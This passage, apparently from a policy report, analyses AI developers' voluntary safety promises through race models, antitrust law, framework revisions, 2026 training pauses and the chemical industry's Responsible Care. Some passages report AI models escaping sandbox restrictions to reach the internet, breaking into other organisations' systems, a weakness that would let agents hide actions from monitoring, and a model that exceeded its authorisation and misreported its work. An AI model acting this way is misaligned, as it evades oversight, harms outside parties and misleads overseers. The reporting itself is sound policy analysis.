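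The argument depends on there being a next period. There might not be one if a win were decisive, for example because the winner's AI built better successors so quickly that nobody could catch up. Even a developer that cared about future profit as much as present profit would break its promise if each period had more than about an 11% chance of being the last. It would be more tempted to do so if going fast made it more likely to win that final race. Rivals that saw a decisive race coming would expect the developer to break its promise and might start racing earlier.

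Having more developers also weakens the threat. Suppose there are five, and a fast one is still four times as likely to win as a careful one. Each earns 19.6 if all are careful and 18.4 if all are fast, while one that goes fast alone earns 46. It gains 26.4 at once and loses only 1.2 in each later period, so the promise holds only if *δ* is at least 0.96. With more developers, it may also be harder to tell who broke the promise, and a race in response also punishes those who kept it.

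Even with two patient developers, care is only one possible outcome, as in a stag hunt. Retaliation also hurts the developer that carries it out, so after a breach both might prefer to forgive and start again. A developer that expects forgiveness is less deterred from breaking its promise. The public would also have reason to prefer forgiveness, because each period of racing raises the expected harm from 50 to 200.

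### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can protect itself by promising to be careful only if its rivals are. A developer that is careful whatever happens earns only 19.6 per period against a fast rival, while one that has made a conditional promise can go fast once it learns what the rival is doing, and earn 46. That protection matters to people in the industry. Huamani reports that in July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

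Conditional promises work only if each developer can tell what the others are doing. Everybody can see a release, but training happens inside data centres. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express compares this problem to verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The article argues that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

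Developers could follow the treaty's example and make promises only about releases. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Promises about releases would be easier to check, but they would not address dangers from models that a company uses internally, and developers could still race to build the strongest unreleased model.

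A condition that every rival must meet is also likely to fail. If a developer has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful, all four will be careful only 66% of the time. If one stops being careful, the others who made the same conditional promise can all be less careful without breaking their word. Tech Trenches makes this objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

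The wording of a conditional promise matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. If a developer promises to be careful unless it has evidence that a rival is not, its precautions stay in place during the uncertainty, though a rival could secretly exploit them. If it promises to be careful only after confirming that every rival is, poor information is enough to excuse everybody. A developer could also limit the condition to rivals close enough to overtake it, since haste by a company two years behind is a poor reason to drop a safeguard.

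### When a safety agreement might be illegal

Developers who exchange conditional promises may be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". US courts treat some of these as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025) explains that an agreement to delay models could count as a restriction of output.

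The paper applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, under which developers would all pause certain work when tests found a dangerous capability in any one developer's model. They described four ways to set it up:

| Arrangement | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
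| Developers sign a contract with one another to pause | Considerable |
| Each developer agrees with the same outside auditor to pause when the auditor reports a danger | Uncertain, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Antitrust law therefore does not excuse a developer for failing to unilaterally delay a dangerous model. It probably also allows the restraint in the repeated race, if each developer is careful only because it expects the other to retaliate. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination as an illegal agreement.

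The September lawsuit may test when unspoken coordination becomes an agreement. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that, according to the complaint, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an agreement, and that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They still have to persuade a court that publicly supporting an idea is the same as agreeing to carry it out.

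The two-developer example shows why such agreements are difficult for antitrust law. If both developers promise to be careful, each earns 49 instead of 46 and customers wait longer for the product, just as they might under a cartel. Yet the expected harm to society falls by 150, and much of that benefit goes to people other than customers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects anonymous opinions from antitrust experts, one contributor argues that a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing such benefits against a loss of competition.

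Many other kinds of safety cooperation, such as joint testing methods and warnings about security flaws, are probably legal already because they don't limit what companies sell. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist has said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can discuss safety without a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025.

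Some lawyers think even a slowdown could be lawful if it resulted from cooperation of this kind. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers created a problem for themselves by talking about pace when they could have stressed common safety procedures and treated later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further and argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

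Antitrust law can also stop companies from agreeing to limit safety. Clubic cites carmakers that worked together on emissions-reduction technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers with a common standard could likewise agree, openly or not, not to exceed it. A general exemption for safety agreements could make such collusion harder to punish.

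Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows.

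The agencies have been slow to do so. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, they took comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026 but had published no replacement when the article appeared. A 2014 official statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq cautions that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

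Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering updated guidance. In November 2026, the department announced a task force on "super intelligence". The task force's planned work, as listed in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, includes guidance on prosecutions and compliance but does not mention agreements between competitors.

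For now, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it comments on a specific plan. Its approval might not be enough, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases too. Congress could offer more certainty. A law on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying collaborations, but Felstead notes in a 2026 article that it excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

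## What have AI developers done when their promises became costly?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

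The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, the most, and Apple met 13%, the fewest. Companies left much more evidence of keeping some promises than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
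| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described its models' abilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Such descriptions also advertise the models. A safety team with the power to delay a launch does nothing for sales, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered theirs. We would expect this pattern if companies mainly keep the promises that suit them.

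Companies can have good reasons for not publishing evidence of how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since describing their defences would make the weights easier to steal. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights and the average was 17%, but the scores can't show whether a company was being secretive or neglectful. They also give full credit for things a company would have done without a promise.

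### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

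Publishing a framework takes little effort, yet some signatories did not do it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with frameworks and six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

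*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments already in other companies' frameworks. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

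The frameworks were vaguest about the costly decisions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A company can hardly break a promise to stay below an intolerable level of risk if it has not defined that level, and if it has, it can change the definition later.

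### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. In the table, "existential safety" covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

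| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Four companies got a lower overall grade than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a higher one. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the decline.

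Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The article took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

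The grades reflect the institute's own views as well as the companies' conduct. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Four of the nine did not. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the method did not suit developers of open models.

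All three reviews rely mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful and cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor safety. Individual decisions are better evidence of what developers do when a promise threatens their lead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not provide the required safeguards. It left the highest levels largely undefined, planning to define them as it learned more.

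Anthropic hoped the policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that both had happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. To meet the policy's third level, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025.

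Anthropic describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable. Its account of the policy's successes does not include any pause, so it seems never to have had to carry out the most expensive part of its promise. It had also already loosened the policy's wording. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

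Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made larger changes:

- It separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.
- It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments".
- It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. None of Anthropic's models at the time required that review.
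- It narrowed the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In effect, Anthropic replaced much of a promise that could make it lose its lead with promises to publish documents, which are far easier to keep.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness. Third, a company acting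 alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had a reason to stop if a safeguard proved impossible. It changed the policy instead because, with rivals still training, it would have lost a great deal by stopping alone and might have achieved little. The two-developer example supports this argument. If both developers are racing and one slows down, that developer gives up 26.4 and the expected harm to society falls from 200 to 170. If both slowed down, the harm would fall to 50, so slowing down alone achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction. Anthropic's defenders can add that a developer that falls behind also loses influence over its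 rivals and access to the most advanced models for safety research.

Still, a lone pause does some good in the example. The expected harm falls by 30, and the rival gains slightly more than the cautious developer loses, so society is better off unless users' losses from the delay exceed the harm it prevents. A pause could do much more good if rivals followed, as they did when Anthropic published a framework in 2023. The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, although the company still got the highest grade for its framework.

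In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly and before it reached the higher levels, instead of waiting until it had a dangerous model and then making an excuse. It also rejected the option of defining those levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, which it considered contrary to the policy's spirit. But a promise that a company withdraws when it expects it to become harder to keep doesn't protect outsiders in the cases they worry about most.

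### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had included provisions about rivals in their frameworks before Anthropic revised its own in 2026. The table compares Anthropic's version 3.0 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025.

| | When the company may do less | Limits on doing less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It does not have a significant lead | It must still publish its plans and the gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry |
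| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | It must confirm this, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None stated in the clause |

Anthropic's condition is similar to how the leader behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so few will ever have a significant lead, and at most one can have it at a time. If every developer adopted this condition, none would have to pause in a close race.

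OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse, because the company must keep its safeguards in place until it has confirmed what a rival has done. Two developers with this clause could not use it to undercut each other, since each would have to remain the more protective of the two. A third developer with weak safeguards could still give both a reason to lower theirs. Google DeepMind's clause leaves the company the most discretion, because it does not specify how many others must adopt similar measures or how much less Google DeepMind might do if too few do.

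Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure risk relative to their competitors, their standards could all weaken together. If each of five developers adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can call its own addition too small to matter, although together they add about five points.

In 2026, executives put similar conditions on their calls for restraint. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. It also objected that no company had committed to move first.

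### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI did stop some of its work that August without waiting for such an agreement. It and Anthropic held back models or paused work several times in 2026, though no law required them to:

| When | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations | About two months, until it released a successor with safeguards to the public |
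| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic paused riskier training tasks and stopped external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | About a week, until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
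| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model until January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause came closest to a developer keeping a written promise at some cost. Miranda (2026) reports in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that the company stopped training its most advanced models after it found security risks in its next model, Astra. OpenAI had said it could not rule out Astra reaching the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which its framework called for a halt until safeguards improved. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. OpenAI seems to have roughly followed its framework, but it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

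OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gives 20 September. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI kept training for about three weeks before it stopped. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training without internet access on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

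The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

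Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model failed the company's own safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI released a replacement nearly two months after the cancellation, a few weeks later than the planned update. Customers could still use the existing Astra model in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only the extra business that an upgrade would have brought.

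OpenAI seems to have remained competitive despite the delay. It claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the test, but it suggests that a developer can stop for a few weeks without falling far behind. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would use up only about a sixth of a three-month lead.

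Anthropic also gave up income to keep a promise. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute index that records this refusal also lists Anthropic among the companies that had gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use, so the promise it kept was narrower than the one it had given up.

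These cases are evidence against a strong version of the underprovision claim, in which a competing developer never gives up time or money for safety unless a law forces it to. They also suggest that written policies can be a poor guide to what developers do, since OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times within months of weakening their pledges to do so. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies held back enough by Shavell's benchmark, because they cannot know how much harm a longer delay would have prevented.

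### Why did they hold back?

If concern for safety explains the pauses, models of companies that care only about profit are too pessimistic. If the companies acted because investigators or investors were watching, the pauses are better evidence for outside pressure than for self-regulation. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Possible reason | What we would expect to see | What happened |
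|---|---|---|
| Concern for safety | Action on dangers that outsiders don't know about, and no restart until the company has dealt with them | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 after its own tests and made repairs before it resumed training |
| Reputation before a share offering | Well-publicised pauses, with less restraint once investors have bought | Anthropic told investors about its delay in advance, but the delay still stood when its shares were trading |
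| Investigations | Pauses that start after officials begin asking questions, and that concern the same problems | Most came after the Hugging Face breach in July, but the limits on Mythos came before it |
| Protecting the company's own systems | Pauses that cover the exposed systems and end after repairs | OpenAI's September pause fits well, while the cancelled release does not |
| Similar steps by rivals | Nobody goes first, and others follow quickly once somebody does | OpenAI announced its August pause 13 days before Anthropic announced its own |

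The cancelled release looks like the best evidence of concern for safety, because outsiders might never have learned about the test results, but a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, and few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results.

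Self-protection and concern for others are just as hard to separate in the September pause. A model that escapes its restrictions could damage OpenAI's own systems or break into other people's, and blocking internet access reduces both dangers. The pause therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that threatened only people outside the company.

The limits on Mythos are more informative. Anthropic restricted the model because it could find security holes that criminals could exploit, and most of the victims would have been strangers to the company. It did so three months before the Hugging Face breach, so it wasn't responding to that breach or the investigations that followed. Anthropic may still have acted partly to protect its reputation, which would suffer if people traced a wave of cyberattacks to its newest model. Giving early access to trusted organisations also let Anthropic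 build business relationships while it worked on safeguards.

OpenAI's restraint after it postponed its share offering is only weak evidence that it had no financial motive. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI delayed the listing until 2027 and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It therefore still had investors to impress. The order of the August pauses also does not show that rivals were irrelevant, because both companies had just learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave each a reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

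The public record best fits a mixture of motives. For most of the pauses, the companies had reasons besides safety to stop, whether self-protection, customers' interests or public pressure, and they could expect to make up a few weeks' delay. A harder test would be whether a company paused for a long time over a danger that customers did not mind, when nobody was investigating and a rival was about to take the lead.

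### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came the day after the first reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Its formal title includes the words "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. This includes checking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
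2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties, names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for what they must test. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a dangerous model. The companies therefore promised to spend money on controls but not to give up a lead over competitors.

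Supporters see the lack of detail as an advantage. The Cato Institute argues that companies can adapt the controls as the technology changes, and that letting them choose an auditor without a government licence avoids the usual problems of licensing. Audits might reveal a faulty process before it caused harm. If an accident still happened, the audit reports could help a court decide whether the company had been negligent. The National Law Review points out that banks and public companies already rely on such independent checks, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

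A company that picks and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, under a headline that calls the problem a "giant loophole". She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has useful experience but would profit from stricter requirements.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate, French-led declaration along with several governments. It calls for shared information about risks and early warnings of serious incidents, but is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against its contents, but that such promises had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow up on them. The record of the 2023 commitments is more mixed than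 he suggests, since the average company could show that it had met about half of the indicators.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each signatory of its accord would form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The signatories also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the hiring deadline falls a month before the one for the standards, so a company could choose its auditor before deciding what the auditor would measure it against.

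## Where has self-regulation failed in other industries?

AI developers have made joint safety promises only since 2023. American chemical companies began a much larger voluntary programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. A law already required them to report their toxic emissions publicly, so economists could compare pollution by companies that joined with pollution by those that didn't.

### One reputation for a whole industry

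The programme was a response to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), adds that chemical companies sell mainly to other manufacturers, so many Americans knew the risks of their products but not the benefits.

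A shared reputation encourages free-riding. Suppose that a safety project costs a company 10 and improves the industry's reputation enough to raise combined profits by 50. A company with 5% of the industry's sales might get 2.5 of that, so it would leave the project to others. A company with 30% would get 15 and pay for the project even if nobody else helped. King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example of a company with so much at stake that it had reason to join regardless of what others did.

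The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required every member to adopt Responsible Care. Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices for matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours. The codes did not set targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

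Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. Nash reports that companies at first had no deadline for adopting the codes, and that only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how each company was doing. From 1996, the association gave the names of the slowest companies to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

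Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it limits how competitors may punish one another. But some scholars thought penalties were unnecessary because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new values would spread through the industry, and companies would learn from one another how to cut pollution more cheaply.

### Who joined?

A programme without penalties may attract the companies that most need to improve their image. A heavy polluter could join, do little and look the same to outsiders as a careful member. If it later had an accident, it could cite its membership in court as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

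King and Lenox looked for this kind of adverse selection in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. The two researchers measured pollution as follows:

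1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year.
3. They scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below this estimate.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

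Companies were more likely to join the programme if their plants polluted heavily for their size and sector, or if they operated in more polluting sectors. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to join. The programme therefore seems to have attracted companies that wanted to hide a poor record as well as those protecting a valuable reputation.

In a 2003 comparison of Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes, Lenox and Nash concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps to prevent this adverse selection. The chemical distributors' association, which Nash describes in her 2002 chapter, carried out such a threat. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site audit.

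Distributors had a strong reason to accept this, because Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the distributors that handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with one that performed badly. A common audit also spared distributors a separate inspection by every manufacturer. The manufacturers were stricter with their distributors than with one another, and Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

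### Did members reduce their pollution?

King and Lenox found that members improved their scores more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996, a period when the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The difference was statistically significant in their basic comparison, but not when they allowed for permanent differences between companies, because they could then estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during those years.

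King and Lenox also compared these years with the period before the programme. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This gap remained statistically significant after they allowed for permanent differences between companies, so it is harder to attribute to members having always been dirtier. One possible explanation is that the programme drew public attention to the companies that stayed out, giving them more reason to improve.

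King and Lenox were cautious about these results. Members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Pollution also changes abruptly when a plant installs new equipment, and the researchers' models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. They considered the evidence that membership slowed improvement weak, but were more confident that membership had not sped it up.

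### Did dirtier companies join, or did members try less hard?

Member plants could be dirtier because heavy polluters joined or because companies put less effort into controlling pollution after joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate these explanations in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by finding reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied.

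The method relies on companies joining the programme with all their plants. If Dow Chemical must clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, joining costs it less, since it has to do some of the required work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Comparing many such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives an estimate of the effect of membership itself.

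The two economists also used companies' membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those companies had joined for other benefits, such as lobbying, and many stayed when the association added the new codes. Using earlier membership allowed the economists to include companies with only one plant.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to a comparable plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect equals nearly four years of lost progress.

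In an earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, members' pollution per employee was roughly 20% higher than that of other plants before the correction for self-selection. After the correction, the difference fell to between 3% and 5%, small enough to be due to chance, so most of the draft's original gap came from which companies joined. In the final version, the corrected estimate for pollution per employee was 15.1%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data and methods.

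The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana, the two plants' emissions would be linked even without Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in their statistical checks, but such checks can't rule it out.

The studies provide good evidence that dirtier companies joined and that the early programme failed to reduce members' emissions. They provide weaker evidence that membership made companies try less hard. The final estimate of 15.9% supports this claim, but the draft's main results do not, and King and Lenox's comparison over time could reflect faster improvement among non-members.

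### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants.

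The larger estimate implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants per year without the programme. That is surprisingly high, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give actual rates of 1.59 for members and 1.12 for non-members. The slides also show that the larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The matched estimate seems more believable, and would mean a reduction of about 30% measured against members' actual rate.

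If the programme did prevent accidents, why didn't it reduce pollution? Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference lies in what each improvement was worth to the company:

| | Preventing accidents | Reducing toxic pollution |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gained | Lower insurance and liability costs | Often little, as no rule limited several of the pollutants |
| What it had to provide | Mainly managers' attention and better procedures | New equipment or redesigned processes |
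| How staff were affected | Safer jobs | Less direct benefit |

Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers. That may have been enough to make them fix problems that were already costing their companies money, but it gave them much less reason to pay for measures that benefited outsiders. If this explanation is right, self-regulation can help companies act in their own interest but does much less to reduce the harm they cause others.

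### What did outside certification change?

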